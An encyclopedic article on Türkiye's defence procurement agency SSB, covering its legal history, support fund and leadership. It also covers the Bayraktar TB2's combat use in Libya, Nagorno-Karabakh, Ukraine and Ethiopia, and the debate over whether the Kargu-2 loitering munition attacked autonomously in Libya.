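# Türkiye's Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB): armed drones, loitering munitions and the Kargu-2 case

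## What SSB is and how it decides, pays for and sells weapons

Savunma Sanayii Başkanlığı (SSB) is the Turkish state agency that buys weapons for the armed forces and the internal security services, pays for their development and coordinates their sale abroad. It works directly under the President and has about a thousand staff. English texts usually call it the Presidency of Defence Industries, but its own pages now use "Secretariat of Defence Industries". Two weapons associated with SSB are better known abroad than the agency itself: the Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone that Türkiye has exported widely, and the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition that UN investigators described in a 2021 report on the war in Libya.

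### Origins and legal status

Türkiye joined NATO in 1952, and for two decades allied military aid left its own arms factories short of orders. When Turkish troops landed in Cyprus in 1974, the United States responded with an arms embargo that lasted from February 1975 to September 1978. According to Daily Sabah, a pro-government newspaper, Türkiye could not take delivery of jets it had paid for or recover aircraft sent away for maintenance, and even spare parts stopped arriving.

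SSB was Türkiye's third attempt to create an organisation that could equip its army. The first was a foundation, paid for by public donations, that started companies such as the electronics maker Aselsan. According to SSB's *About Us*, it soon became clear that a foundation alone could not equip a modern army. A state enterprise for defence equipment followed but achieved little. On 7 November 1985, parliament passed Law No. 3238, which set up an agency to run projects, a committee of senior officials to choose them and a fund to pay for them. That arrangement remains, although the agency's name and the office it reports to have changed.

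| Date | Legal act | Name of the agency | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1985 | Law No. 3238 | Defence Industry Development and Support Administration Office (SAGEB) | Ministry of National Defence |
| 1989 | Decree-Law No. 390 | Undersecretariat for Defence Industries (SSM) | Ministry of National Defence |
| 24 December 2017 | Decree-Law No. 696 | Undersecretariat for Defence Industries (SSM) | President |
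| July 2018 | Decree-Law No. 703 and Presidential Decree No. 7 | SSB | President |

Decree-Law No. 703 of July 2018 gave the agency its new name, according to Sayıştay (2025), the Turkish court of accounts. Presidential Decree No. 7 then set out the agency's duties and powers anew. It appeared in the Official Gazette on 15 July 2018, according to a ruling on the decree by Anayasa Mahkemesi (2020), the Constitutional Court.

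The December 2017 decree took the defence minister out of the agency's chain of command. Until then, the agency belonged to the defence ministry, which also presented its budget to parliament, according to Sayıştay's *Savunma Sanayii Müsteşarlığı 2016 Yılı Düzenlilik Denetim Raporu*. The head of SSB now reports to the President and has a seat on the Defence Industry Executive Committee, which decides which projects go ahead. The minister still sits on the committee too.

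Şahin (2020), in *Explaining the Expansion of Turkey's Arms Industry*, compared the structure of 1985 with that of 2019. In 1985 the Executive Committee had three members: the prime minister, the chief of the general staff and the defence minister. Officers held more than half the seats on a separate coordination committee. By 2019 the coordination committee no longer existed, the commanders of the army, navy and air force had no seat anywhere in the structure, and the chief of the general staff was the only soldier left on the Executive Committee. Şahin interprets the change as a shift from military to civilian influence, which the governing party wanted so that economic aims would count for more in arms projects. *Transformation of the Turkish Defense Industry* (2020), an article written in the agency's own voice, describes the shift as one of the changes that followed the failed coup of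 July 2016. The two explanations are broadly compatible. But "civilian" is slightly misleading, since two of the three Executive Committee members in 1985 were already civilians. The new feature is that the President chairs the committee and appoints all its other members.

### From requirement to export

If the Turkish land forces want a new armed drone, the need must first be included in the armed forces' Strategic Target Plan, which guides the Executive Committee's purchases for the military. (The Interior Ministry's security priorities guide purchases for the gendarmerie, the coast guard and the police.) The request then goes to the committee. SSB's *Defence Industry Executive Committee* lists the members as the President, the Vice President, the ministers of treasury and finance, interior, national defence, and industry and technology, the chief of the general staff and the head of SSB.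 The President calls the meetings and sets the agenda, and SSB does the secretarial work. The committee decides whether Turkish firms will produce the drone or Türkiye will buy it abroad, and it can instruct SSB to fund research, have a prototype built or pay a manufacturer in advance.

SSB turns that decision into a contract. The forces supply the specification and technical standards, while SSB settles the price, schedule and financing, taking into account what the Defence Industry Support Fund can afford. The fund then pays. At the acceptance stage, SSB uses quality controls to check the finished drones against the contract. If the project runs into trouble, SSB is responsible for resolving it with the institutions and companies concerned.

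If another country wants to buy the same drone, the Executive Committee makes the policy decisions, and SSB coordinates the export and any offset deal, in which the seller agrees to place work or purchases in the buyer's country. The Ministry of National Defence, which controlled SSB until 2017, still issues the separate export licence, under Law No. 5201 of 2004 on the control of arms manufacturers.

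SSB is a shareholder in some of the companies it buys from. It owns 34 percent of STM, the engineering company that makes the Kargu-2, according to Sayıştay, and 45 percent of Turkish Aerospace, which builds aircraft and drones. Aselsan belongs to the armed forces' foundation, which, according to Şahin, also moved from the military's side to the Presidency in the same reforms. Baykar, which makes the TB2, is a private firm owned by the Bayraktar family and does not appear among SSB's holdings. SSB buys from Baykar and promotes its exports.

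### The Support Fund

SSB manages the fund, which is held at the central bank outside the general budget. Its main income is a share of the receipts from income tax, corporation tax, motor vehicle tax, and inheritance and transfer tax. This gives the fund the steady income the founders wanted, which does not depend on each year's budget. Because the fund is not in the annual budget law, the ordinary procedure for allotting and releasing money to state departments does not apply to it.

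In 2024 the fund took in 215.4 billion lira, roughly $6.5 billion at that year's average exchange rate, and spent 171.3 billion. These totals come from Sayıştay's September 2025 audit, in which the auditors judged the accounts reliable. Goods and services made up 168.2 billion of the spending, which the published statement reports as a single line, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much went to the Kargu-2 or any other weapon. Secrecy law also excludes fund-financed projects from the performance-based budgeting that SSB otherwise has to follow.

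Running the agency costs little by comparison, about 1 billion lira in 2024. The fund also provides most of that money, up to 2 percent of its revenue, according to SSB's *2026 YILI KURUMSAL MALİ DURUM VE BEKLENTİLER RAPORU* (2026).

The fund's growth is clearer from its share of public money than from lira totals, which inflation swells. Sakar and Kıratoğlu (2026), in *Mali saydamlık–güvenlik ikileminde Savunma Sanayii Destekleme Fonu*, traced the fund from 2006 to 2024. They found that it was small and stable until 2013, grew faster from 2014 to 2017, and jumped from 2018 onwards, when its shares of public spending and national output both almost doubled. The jump coincides with the agency's move to the President, but the study is descriptive and cannot separate the effect of the new chain of command from that of Türkiye's security situation in the same years. It does establish that the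 fund is now large enough to affect the budget deficit noticeably, which makes its position outside the budget harder to treat as a technicality.

### Demir and Görgün

İsmail Demir ran the agency from 11 April 2014 to 5 June 2023, and it was transferred to the President midway through his term. The policy he stood for, Turkish designs from Turkish firms, predates his term. In a 2021 interview for SSB's 36th anniversary, carried by Daily Sabah, Demir named a May 2004 Executive Committee meeting as the turning point. Şahin cites an estimate that dependence on foreign suppliers had dropped from 75 percent to below 50 percent by 2013.

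Demir raised SSB's ambition to "full independence", meaning that Türkiye should own every technology it considers critical. He also widened the programme. SSB had 62 projects in 2002 and about 750 in 2021, of which roughly half had begun in the previous five years. During his tenure a presidential decree gave SSB an overseas organisation to market Turkish weapons, as haber.aero reported, and Demir asked Turkish ambassadors to support arms exports in the countries where they served. He also issued the official denial about the Kargu-2.

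Haluk Görgün, previously the head of Aselsan, succeeded Demir on 5 June 2023 and still holds the post. He has kept the aim of self-sufficiency and put new emphasis on skilled people. The Executive Committee approved his National Competence Initiative on 6 August 2024, according to SSB's *Kariyer ve Yetkinlik Buluşmaları* (2025). The initiative prepares students and young engineers for work on high technology. In an interview in Al Defaiya's *Türkiye’s Presidency of Defense Industries (SSB) Celebrates 40th Anniversary* (2025), Görgün called it the most important of the nearly 1,400 projects SSB was then managing.

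Exports under him rose from $7.1 billion in 2024 to $10.05 billion in 2025, according to figures he gave in Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's defense, aviation exports cross $10B threshold in 2025*. The target for 2027 is $11.5 billion, TRT Haber's *Savunmada 2027 hedefi* reported. By November 2026 there were close to 1,500 projects and the local share of production had reached 83 percent, according to Yeni Akit's *150 milyar doları aştı! Türkiye savunmada destan yazıyor* (2026).

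The trend in these numbers is believable, but nearly all of them come from SSB's heads or from media close to the government, and the details are not always consistent. Görgün said exports rose about 48 percent in 2025, but his two totals imply a rise closer to 42 percent. The number of projects is also a loose measure of output. SSB's own history lists 667 projects worth about $60 billion for 2018. Three years later, when there were about eighty more projects, Demir put their value at just over $60 billion.

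### The US sanctions

On 14 December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on SSB, Demir and several other SSB officials because Türkiye had bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. It did so under the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA), a 2017 law that penalises large arms deals with Russia. The main effect on SSB was a ban on US export licences for any goods or technology going to the agency. The sanctions also froze any assets Demir held in the United States and restricted his access to US visas.

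Türkiye had already lost its place in the programme for the F-35, the American stealth fighter, over the same purchase. That exclusion rests partly on a separate law, passed by Congress in 2019, that forbids F-35 sales to Türkiye for as long as it possesses the S-400. Ending the sanctions on SSB would therefore not be enough for Türkiye to get the aircraft.

The sanctions were still in place in early December 2026, despite several announcements that suggested otherwise. In Ankara on 7 July, President Trump said, "We're going to be taking the sanctions off." Congressman Darrell Issa later declared that the administration had decided on "no sanctions against Türkiye", but SSB remained on the US Treasury's list (Hürriyet Daily News, *US lawmaker says ‘no sanctions’ on Türkiye, urges F-16 upgrades*). On 2 October, when a reporter asked why the sanctions were still there, Trump said he saw no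 obstacle to lifting them but gave no date (Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump sees no obstacle to lifting Türkiye sanctions*). On 1 December he said that Türkiye had agreed to give up its S-400s. Two days later, Turkish defence officials were still speaking of contacts aimed at lifting the sanctions (Hürriyet Daily News, *Defense officials*).

It is hard to judge how much damage the sanctions did. Turkish officials argue that embargoes spur the industry on. Exports grew under the sanctions, so the ban did not cripple the industry, but the growth may have had other causes. The industry also still lacks the full independence that Demir wanted, since Türkiye's new fighter jet, the KAAN, needs American engines. In July 2026 the foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, expressed confidence that Türkiye would get them, now that the deadline for Congress to object had passed, according to Today.Az's *Turkiye seeks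 end to CAATSA sanctions, expects progress on F-35 program* (2026).

### Armed drones, loitering munitions and autonomous weapons

An armed drone, such as the TB2, is a reusable unmanned aircraft that releases its weapons and flies home. A loitering munition, such as the Kargu-2, is itself the weapon. It waits over an area, then dives at a target and destroys itself in the strike. Both terms describe hardware, whereas "autonomous weapon" describes how the decision to attack is made. It applies to any weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The same model of loitering munition may or may not be an autonomous weapon, depending on its software and on how its operators use it. Much confusion comes from sales brochures, where "autonomous" often refers only to flight. A drone that takes off, follows a route, holds its position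 in wind and lands without a pilot is autonomous in that sense, and so is a swarm whose members keep their distance from one another, but a person may still choose the targets. If an operator has to approve or carry out each strike, an arrangement known as man-in-the-loop, the machine may fly itself but a person decides whom or what it attacks. Software that keeps a camera locked on a vehicle after an operator has chosen it does not make a weapon autonomous either, because the operator selected the target.

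## The Bayraktar TB2: how it was built, used and exported

The Bayraktar TB2 is a slow, propeller-driven drone that can circle for about a day and drop small guided bombs. C4Defence (2018), a Turkish defence magazine, gave its cruising speed as 70 knots, roughly the speed of a car on a motorway, its ceiling as 24,000 feet and its communication range as 150 kilometres. It cannot outrun a modern air defence missile, so its survival depends largely on what its owner has done beforehand about the enemy's missiles. This preparation has varied greatly between the wars in which the TB2 has fought.

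### SSB's contract and Baykar's aircraft

Baykar developed the TB2 in a joint venture with the Kale Group, a Turkish industrial company. They began work on a prototype in 2007 and flew it in June 2009, according to Army Technology. SSB then gave the joint venture a contract for further development and serial production in December 2011, according to Grey Dynamics' *Bayraktar TB-2*. Turkish Aerospace was already developing a larger and more expensive drone, the Anka. Grey Dynamics says the new aircraft had to combine the Anka's endurance and ability to strike with the low cost of Baykar's design. Scramble, a Dutch aviation magazine, also reports that Baykar developed the TB2 at SSB's request, after experience with an earlier model, the Çaldıran.

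The TB2 first flew in April 2014 according to Grey Dynamics, or in August according to Scramble. April is more likely, because Encyclopedia's *Bayraktar Tactical UAS* (2022) lists an altitude record of 27,030 feet that the drone set on 14 June 2014. By June 2015 the armed forces had twelve TB2s, which they used for surveillance. The armed version followed that December, when a TB2 test-fired the MAM-L, a small guided bomb made by the Turkish missile company Roketsan. The reported accuracy of 100 percent means little without the number of shots. The drone first saw combat in 2016, against Kurdish militants inside Türkiye, according to Peria-Peigne (2023), an analyst at the French institute IFRI.

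SSB commissioned the aircraft, contracted for its development and bought it in quantity. Baykar designed and built it with its partner, and Roketsan supplied the bomb. In January 2026, Baykar (2026) said that it had financed all its drone projects since 2003 from its own resources. That is hard to reconcile with a state contract that covered development as well as production, unless Baykar counts what SSB paid it as its own money. Either way, SSB gave Baykar a large first customer, which the company could not have bought with its own funds and which used the drone in combat before any foreign government had ordered it.

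Baykar also had political help. President Erdoğan's son-in-law runs the company, and Peria-Peigne writes that the government backed it even against Turkish competitors. He adds that, in the purges after the 2016 coup attempt, the government removed several officers who had criticised the reliability of the TB2's command link, although their part in the coup was "highly dubious". If he is right, officers had good reason not to criticise the drone afterwards, and Turkish praise for its performance deserves some caution.

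### Who decides a strike

A crew in a ground control station flies the TB2 and controls its weapons. Scramble says the crew can do this over a Turkish satellite link. In this man-in-the-loop arrangement, the crew watches the picture from a camera turret under the aircraft, picks a target, marks it with a laser and releases a bomb that steers towards the mark. Encyclopedia credits the TB2 with a record for "autonomous" flight endurance, set in August 2014 at 24 hours and 34 minutes, but "autonomous" here describes only the flying.

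Because the TB2 relies on a crew, an enemy can cut them off from the aircraft by jamming the link, and the drone is of little use to them without a good camera. The crew need not belong to the army fighting the war. In Libya, Turkish personnel operated the TB2s.

### Libya, 2019 and 2020

In April 2019 commander Khalifa Haftar's forces (HAF) attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA). Libya had been under a UN arms embargo since 2011, but foreign governments armed both sides. Türkiye sent the GNA twelve TB2s between May and July 2019, according to *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, International Security, 2022).

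The drones achieved little at first. The fullest official account is the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), written by the independent investigators who monitor the embargo for the UN Security Council. They found that at the end of 2019 the ground war was at a stalemate and HAF's jets, helicopters and Chinese-made drones dominated most of the country's skies. The GNA's TB2s could carry out only local strikes. HAF could attack them on the ground at the Tripoli and Misratah airports, and those that took off were "easily destroyed in the air" by the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air defence system supplied by the United Arab Emirates.

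Türkiye then signed a military agreement with the GNA on 27 November 2019 and sent much more than drones. Turkish frigates off the coast formed what the Panel calls an air defence "umbrella", Hawk missiles protected the airports of Tripoli and Misratah, and anti-aircraft guns covered other important sites. HAF lost control of the air over western Libya early in 2020, so Türkiye could land weapons there without interference. Turkish advisers trained in NATO tactics reorganised the GNA's planning, and its units could then react faster than HAF's, which had to refer every military decision to the highest level of command.

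Türkiye protected the drones more directly with jamming. It brought in Koral, an electronic warfare system that, according to Calcara and colleagues, blinded HAF's air defences and so let the GNA resume its drone strikes. The Panel credits Koral with jamming HAF's drones. By June 2020 the GNA had driven HAF away from Tripoli.

Calcara and colleagues report that the GNA still lost 22 of its 24 TB2s between early 2019 and mid-2020. They cite counts of up to six losses in 2019 and sixteen in the first half of 2020, crashes included, so most of the losses came after Türkiye had stepped in. Turkish support opened gaps in HAF's defences for long enough to do damage, and new drones replaced the lost ones, but the support evidently did not make the TB2 hard to shoot down. In May 2020 HAF's air defence crews got around the jamming by switching off their radars and aiming with cameras. They shot down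 several more drones, but by then they had lost the battle for Tripoli.

These figures are estimates. Shephard's market analysis *Bayraktar TB2* notes that nobody ever confirmed the Libyan purchase, and estimates from the losses that it comprised 20 aircraft worth $107.6 million.

The Panel judged that the advanced technology Türkiye introduced was "a decisive element" in HAF's defeat in western Libya, and that remote air technology combined with good intelligence had "turned the tide". Calcara and colleagues call the drones useful but not decisive. These judgements differ less than they seem to, since the Panel was crediting the combination of ships, missiles, jammers, advisers and drones. They are not fully independent, because both draw on a November 2020 paper by Jason Pack and Wolfgang Pusztai of the Middle East Institute, which is also a source for the figure of 22 losses.

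### The letters to SSTEK

It is less clear how the GNA paid for Turkish weapons. In November 2019, photographs of three internal GNA letters appeared on social media. The letters were about payments to a Turkish company called SSTEK, and the Panel reproduced them with translations.

| Date of letter | Sender | Sum for SSTEK |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2019 | Fathi Bashagha, interior minister | €70.4 million |
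| 17 July 2019 | Muhammad Hadid, comptroller-general | €169.9 million |
| 3 November 2019 | Fathi Bashagha, interior minister | €169 million |

SSTEK, founded in 2016, is a wholly owned subsidiary of SSB that sets up companies or takes stakes in them to develop critical technologies, according to its entry in the catalogue of SAHA Expo, a Turkish arms fair. C4Defence's *SSTEK Turns 10* traces it to a decision of the Defence Industry Executive Committee on 9 March 2016.

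The Panel concluded from the recipient's identity that the payments were "almost certain" to be for military materiel supplied in breach of the embargo. That is a reasonable inference, but the letters are only requests for money for "specific necessities" of the interior ministry. They do not mention drones or any other weapon, or show that the central bank ever paid. The Panel wrote to ask about them in December 2019 and received no reply.

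The three sums also can't safely be added together, because the second and third may concern the same purchase. They are almost equal, and in the third letter Bashagha replaced an October request for a letter of credit with one for a direct transfer. The June letter dates from the months when the first TB2s were arriving, so the payment could have been for drones, but the ministry could just as well have been buying armoured vehicles.

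### Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

The TB2 became famous when Azerbaijan used it in the war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, which began on 27 September 2020. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed around sixty air defence systems in the opening phase. Armenia shot down only two TB2s in the whole war, according to an open-source count cited by Calcara and colleagues. They compare this war with the one in Libya and with the fighting around Idlib in Syria earlier in 2020.

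| Campaign | Air defences the drones faced | Drones lost |
|---|---|---|
| Western Libya, 2019 to mid-2020 | Pantsir S-1 | 22 of the GNA's 24 |
| Idlib, March 2020 | Russian-made short-range systems | 10 Turkish drones of all types in a few days |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, autumn 2020 | Mostly Soviet systems from the 1960s and 1970s | 2 TB2s |

The aircraft was much the same each time, so something else must explain the different results. Many of Armenia's missile systems could not reach a TB2 at its normal height, and some of the radars could not track so small a target. Azerbaijan also flew old Antonov An-2 biplanes, converted to remote control, over the front as bait. Armenian radars revealed their positions when they locked on to the biplanes, and Azerbaijan then attacked the radars. Türkiye contributed jamming equipment, crews and advice, and according to some sources Turkish commanders oversaw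 the drone campaign. More modern Russian-made systems shot down drones later in the war, but they were too few and came too late.

Ukraine bought its first TB2s in a $69 million deal in 2019, and its navy reportedly ordered more in 2021. It received further aircraft after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, some donated by Baykar and some paid for by crowdfunding, which made it the second-largest customer, according to Shephard. TB2s hit Russian columns in the first weeks, while Russia's air defences were badly coordinated. After Russia coordinated them better, Ukraine could seldom use the TB2 that way, and both sides came to rely on much smaller and cheaper drones. The American analyst Stacie Pettyjohn concluded in CNAS's *Drones Are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine but in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024) that even the large number of drones in use had not fundamentally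 changed the character of war.

### Did such drones revolutionise war?

After Nagorno-Karabakh, commentators called drones a "magic bullet", and two scholars predicted that they would soon "help decide the fate of nations". Calcara and colleagues divide this view into three claims: drones favour the attacker because they evade air defences, they let weak armies catch up with strong ones, and they make close combat unnecessary. Their own theory is that air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding since at least the 1960s. Drones, like other aircraft, must avoid detection while defenders try to find them, and whichever side lacks the skills and supporting equipment suffers heavy losses.

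The claim about close combat has the least support. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to capture Shusha, the city whose fall ended the Nagorno-Karabakh war. They then fought in the streets without drones, which fog had grounded.

The loss figures also count heavily against the idea that drones get through air defences unaided. They show that the TB2 is vulnerable, but not that it is poor value for money. Calcara and colleagues treat the destruction of 22 drones as a failure, but no pilot died, and at Shephard's prices all 22 together cost about $118 million, roughly the price of one or two modern fighter jets. A government may well accept that cost to break a siege.

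Whether drones help the weak is harder to settle. Azerbaijan spent more than three times as much on defence as Armenia in 2020, so its victory was not surprising. In Libya, however, the GNA was losing in 2019 and had won by the middle of 2020. Calcara and colleagues reply that Türkiye's wider intervention helped the GNA, after the first TB2s had not. This seems right, but it doesn't settle the question, since Türkiye, a middling military power, could change the course of another country's war partly because it had a cheap armed aircraft of its own to send. A later article, *The drone revolution?*, criticises the debate for leaving little room between believers and sceptics, and calls for theories that pay closer attention to politics.

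The sceptics have the better case on the narrower military question. The TB2 does well where its owner can suppress the enemy's air defences or where those defences are weak or absent. A country that buys only the drones can expect them to do well only in the second situation, which usually means a war against rebels.

### Buyers and cameras

At the end of January 2026, Baykar counted TB2 export contracts with 36 countries. An independent running list by Oryx (2021), a blog that tracks military equipment through open sources, has shown 31 confirmed foreign clients, compared with eight for the American MQ-9 Reaper. Qatar was the TB2's first foreign client, with six aircraft. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 Baykar was still delivering TB2s under earlier contracts.

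Baykar's exports reached $2.2 billion in 2025, or 88 percent of its revenue. These exports made up a little over a fifth of all Turkish defence and aviation exports, down from a third in 2023, so SSB is less dependent on one firm than it was, even though Baykar is still growing.

The TB2 relied on foreign parts more than its marketing implied. Its camera turret, used to find targets and mark them for bombs, came from the Canadian manufacturer Wescam. In October 2020 Canada suspended the export permits while it investigated reports that Azerbaijan was using the cameras in Nagorno-Karabakh. It cancelled the permits in April 2021 after concluding that this use broke assurances Türkiye had given.

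Türkiye turned to a substitute from Aselsan, the Common Aperture Targeting System (CATS). In February 2022 İsmail Demir, then head of SSB, announced that the agency had delivered a new batch of TB2s with CATS to Turkish users, according to Shephard. The replacement was only partial. The TB2s of Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Morocco reportedly carry the Wescam camera, and Turkmenistan has displayed one with a camera from the German company Hensoldt. In a diplomatic bargain, Canada began to consider permits again, case by case, in January 2024, after Türkiye had approved Sweden's entry into NATO. By then Türkiye had less need of the cameras.

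### The strike on Dedebit

Around midnight on Friday 7 January 2022, an airstrike hit a camp for displaced people at Dedebit in Tigray, the northern Ethiopian region where the government had been fighting local forces since November 2020. The camp housed Tigrayans who had suffered serious abuses by forces from the neighbouring Amhara region a few months earlier. Garowe Online's *Fresh airstrike in Ethiopia kills 56 people at camp for internally displaced* cites two aid workers who put the toll at 56 dead and at least 30 wounded, many of them children. They said local authorities had confirmed the number of dead. The Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the government, gave the same number, so the count may rest on a single local source. The UN's humanitarian office spoke of "scores of civilian casualties", according to ReliefWeb's *Agencies suspend Tigray aid as ‘scores’ are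 killed due to airstrikes*.

Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded from the wounds and the extent of the damage that the attackers had most likely used a variant of the MAM-L, the bomb made for the TB2, with an "enhanced blast" warhead. This type of warhead destroys a wider area than an ordinary one of the same size. The National (2022) reported that survivors and aid workers had also recovered debris. The evidence is stronger for the bomb than for the aircraft, because other light aircraft can also carry the MAM-L. Human Rights Watch found no sign of a military target at the site, although witnesses had heard artillery to the northwest in the preceding weeks. Laetitia Bader, its director for the Horn of Africa, called the strike "an apparent war crime" because guided bombs are aimed at a chosen target.

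Ethiopia's military and government spokesmen did not immediately respond to questions about the attack, but the government had earlier denied targeting civilians. Some aid agencies suspended work in the area for fear of more drone strikes, and the survivors had to move again. Türkiye had signed a defence cooperation agreement with Ethiopia in 2021 without publishing the details, according to BBC's *Tigray conflict*. By December 2021, weeks before the attack on Dedebit, the United States had raised its concern with the Turkish government about drone sales to Ethiopia.

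## The Kargu-2 and the UN report on Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which documented the TB2s there, also reported a much smaller Turkish weapon, the Kargu-2, and called it a lethal autonomous weapons system. Within three months, journalists were asking whether a machine had hunted people on its own for the first time. The Panel was confident that Türkiye had sent the Kargu-2 to Libya, but published very little about how it was used there.

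### The weapon and its buyers

The Kargu is a four-rotor drone that one soldier can carry and prepare for flight in under a minute. Its maker, STM, calls it simply the Kargu in brochures. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, a survey of 24 such weapons, Watts and Bode (2023) describe the Kargu-2 as an updated version of a drone that the Turkish military ordered in 2017.

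STM's *Loitering Munition System KARGU*, a brochure whose file name dates it to May 2026, lists a weight of about 7 kilograms with a warhead and a width of about 70 centimetres without the propellers. The drone cruises at 72 kilometres an hour, attacks at up to 150 and flies for up to half an hour. One warhead, for use against people, scatters 840 small metal fragments, and another pierces 300 millimetres of armour steel. If the operator calls off an attack, the drone can return.

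The Kargu's published range is 6.5 kilometres, or 10 with an external antenna. This is the range of its radio link, which an earlier STM brochure labels "communication range". In half an hour at cruising speed, the drone would fly about 36 kilometres, so it could travel much further if it did not need its operator.

Turkish forces have had the Kargu since 2018 and reportedly used it along the Syrian border. By June 2020 they had ordered at least 500, according to Watts and Bode, who also list an unnamed foreign user, reportedly Azerbaijan. The first European sale came in January 2026, when STM's *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026) announced contracts with an unnamed country that belongs to both NATO and the European Union. STM will fit the Kargu and the Alpagu, a smaller fixed-wing munition, to the buyer's armoured vehicles and connect them to battle management software. STM says 15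 countries on four continents use its drones of all types, but the number of Kargu buyers is not public.

### How STM's description changed

STM has changed how it describes the Kargu over the years. The older wording appears in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone*, a product text from November 2020, and in the quotations that Watts and Bode collected. The newer wording first appears in mid-2021. STM's brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, whose file name is dated August 2021, uses it.

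| Date | Where the wording appears | Who carries out the attack | Help with finding targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Promotional video, quoted by Watts and Bode | "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates" | Software that detects a stationary pick-up truck |
| November 2020 | Product text in sUAS News | "autonomous and manual modes"; "Autonomous and Precise Hit" | Machine learning on board, for static or moving targets |
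| August 2021 | STM brochure | Strike "fully performed by the operator" | "Automatic Target Recognition System" |
| January 2026 | STM press release | "entirely under operator control", for detection as well as attack | Artificial intelligence and image processing |
| May 2026 | STM brochure | Man-in-the-loop control, mentioned only for attacks on radio transmitters | Target recognition; a sensor that detects transmitters autonomously |

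Watts and Bode attribute the change in STM's language to the UN report. A post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2023) also contrasts the company's language before and after the report. The timing makes that explanation convincing, but the new wording does not show whether STM removed a function from the Kargu or only removed a sentence from its advertising.

Some details suggest that the product changed less than the text did. In the August 2021 brochure, STM still offered automatic target recognition. It also offered a radio-frequency seeker for the Kargu, a sensor that detects transmissions, and listed "automatic target selection" among the seeker's features. The brochure also promoted Kerkes, software that lets STM's drones carry out missions without satellite navigation or radio contact. Together, these parts would provide much of what a self-targeting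 weapon needs, even if STM never combined them in that way.

The older wording is weak evidence too. As in other sales brochures, "autonomous" may refer only to flight, and the 2020 text is carelessly worded, with a claim that a soldier can *carry* the drone in autonomous and manual modes. The "fire-and-forget" attack in the 2018 video begins with a person typing in coordinates, so a person has chosen where the drone will strike, much as with an ordinary guided missile. The phrase "Autonomous and Precise Hit" is harder to read as referring only to flight. It shows that STM was happy for buyers to believe the Kargu could attack by itself, which is some reason to think that it could.

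### Paragraphs 63 and 64

The Panel mentioned the Kargu-2 while explaining how illegal arms deliveries had changed the course of the war. The mention comes in a passage about the GNA offensive that the Libyan prime minister announced on 27 March 2020.

In paragraph 63, the Panel wrote that retreating HAF units and their supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". It gave the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions as examples of such systems. The Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

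The "or" in the first sentence leaves unclear which weapons carried out the attacks. TB2s with human crews could have carried out most or all of them. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons were able to do, and a weapon that does not require a data link to an operator can still have one. The Panel gave no place or date for any attack by a Kargu-2, and it did not write that one had attacked anyone without an operator or that anyone had died.

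A Kargu that flew to coordinates entered before launch would need no data link, but a person would have picked the target, so it would not be an autonomous weapon. Only the word "find" implies that the drones searched for something to attack. The case for an autonomous attack therefore depends heavily on that word, which is part of a phrase that the Panel put in quotation marks and did not explain.

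In paragraph 64, the Panel went further, writing that retreating HAF units suffered "continual harassment" from both armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons systems. It evidently believed that both kinds of weapon were used. But it had applied the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" loosely enough to include loitering munitions in general, so the passage does not show who or what selected the targets.

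In the same paragraph, the Panel uses "significant casualties" to mean losses of Pantsir S-1 air defence systems, though crews may well have died with them. The phrase follows a mention of the Pantsirs, and the sentence goes on to explain that "these" suffered casualties even when "used in a passive electro-optical role", that is, aiming with cameras while the radar was off. That description fits a missile system and would hardly fit a soldier. James Vincent of The Verge took the phrase to mean losses among HAF's forces, in an article that Rešlová reprints as teaching material in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

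### The evidence behind the passage

One footnote lists the sources for the whole account of the campaign: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published papers, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The two sentences about the Kargu-2 and its programming have no separate source note, so an outsider cannot tell whether the claim about data links came from an officer who had seen the drones in use or from an STM advertisement. The Panel said, however, that it relied on corroborated evidence throughout.

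The Panel referred readers to annex 30, a one-page infographic, for more on the Kargu-2. It used such infographics to document breaches of the embargo. To establish a breach, it only had to show that the weapon had reached Libya from Türkiye, regardless of whether the drone chose its own targets.

The Panel's table of illegal transfers to the GNA lists the Kargu-2 as identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began and shortly before HAF withdrew from the Tripoli area in early June. The weapon may have arrived before the Panel identified it, but later accounts that place an autonomous attack in March 2020 are more precise than the Panel was. The Panel dated the announcement of the offensive to March and wrote that the attacks on retreating forces came "subsequently".

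The same table lists another weapon that fits part of the description better, an Israeli-made Harpy that the Panel identified on the GNA's side on 6 April 2020. The Harpy is a loitering munition that searches for radar signals and dives at their source without waiting for an operator's approval. Its manufacturer advertises it as a "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon". Watts and Bode list Türkiye among its users, although the Panel did not establish who had sent this one. The Panel may have been thinking partly of the Harpy when it wrote that autonomous weapons had helped to defeat the Pantsirs, since the Harpy is designed to attack radars like theirs. But the Harpy can only be part of the explanation, because it cannot home in on a lorry, or on a Pantsir whose radar is switched off, and the Panel named the Kargu-2.

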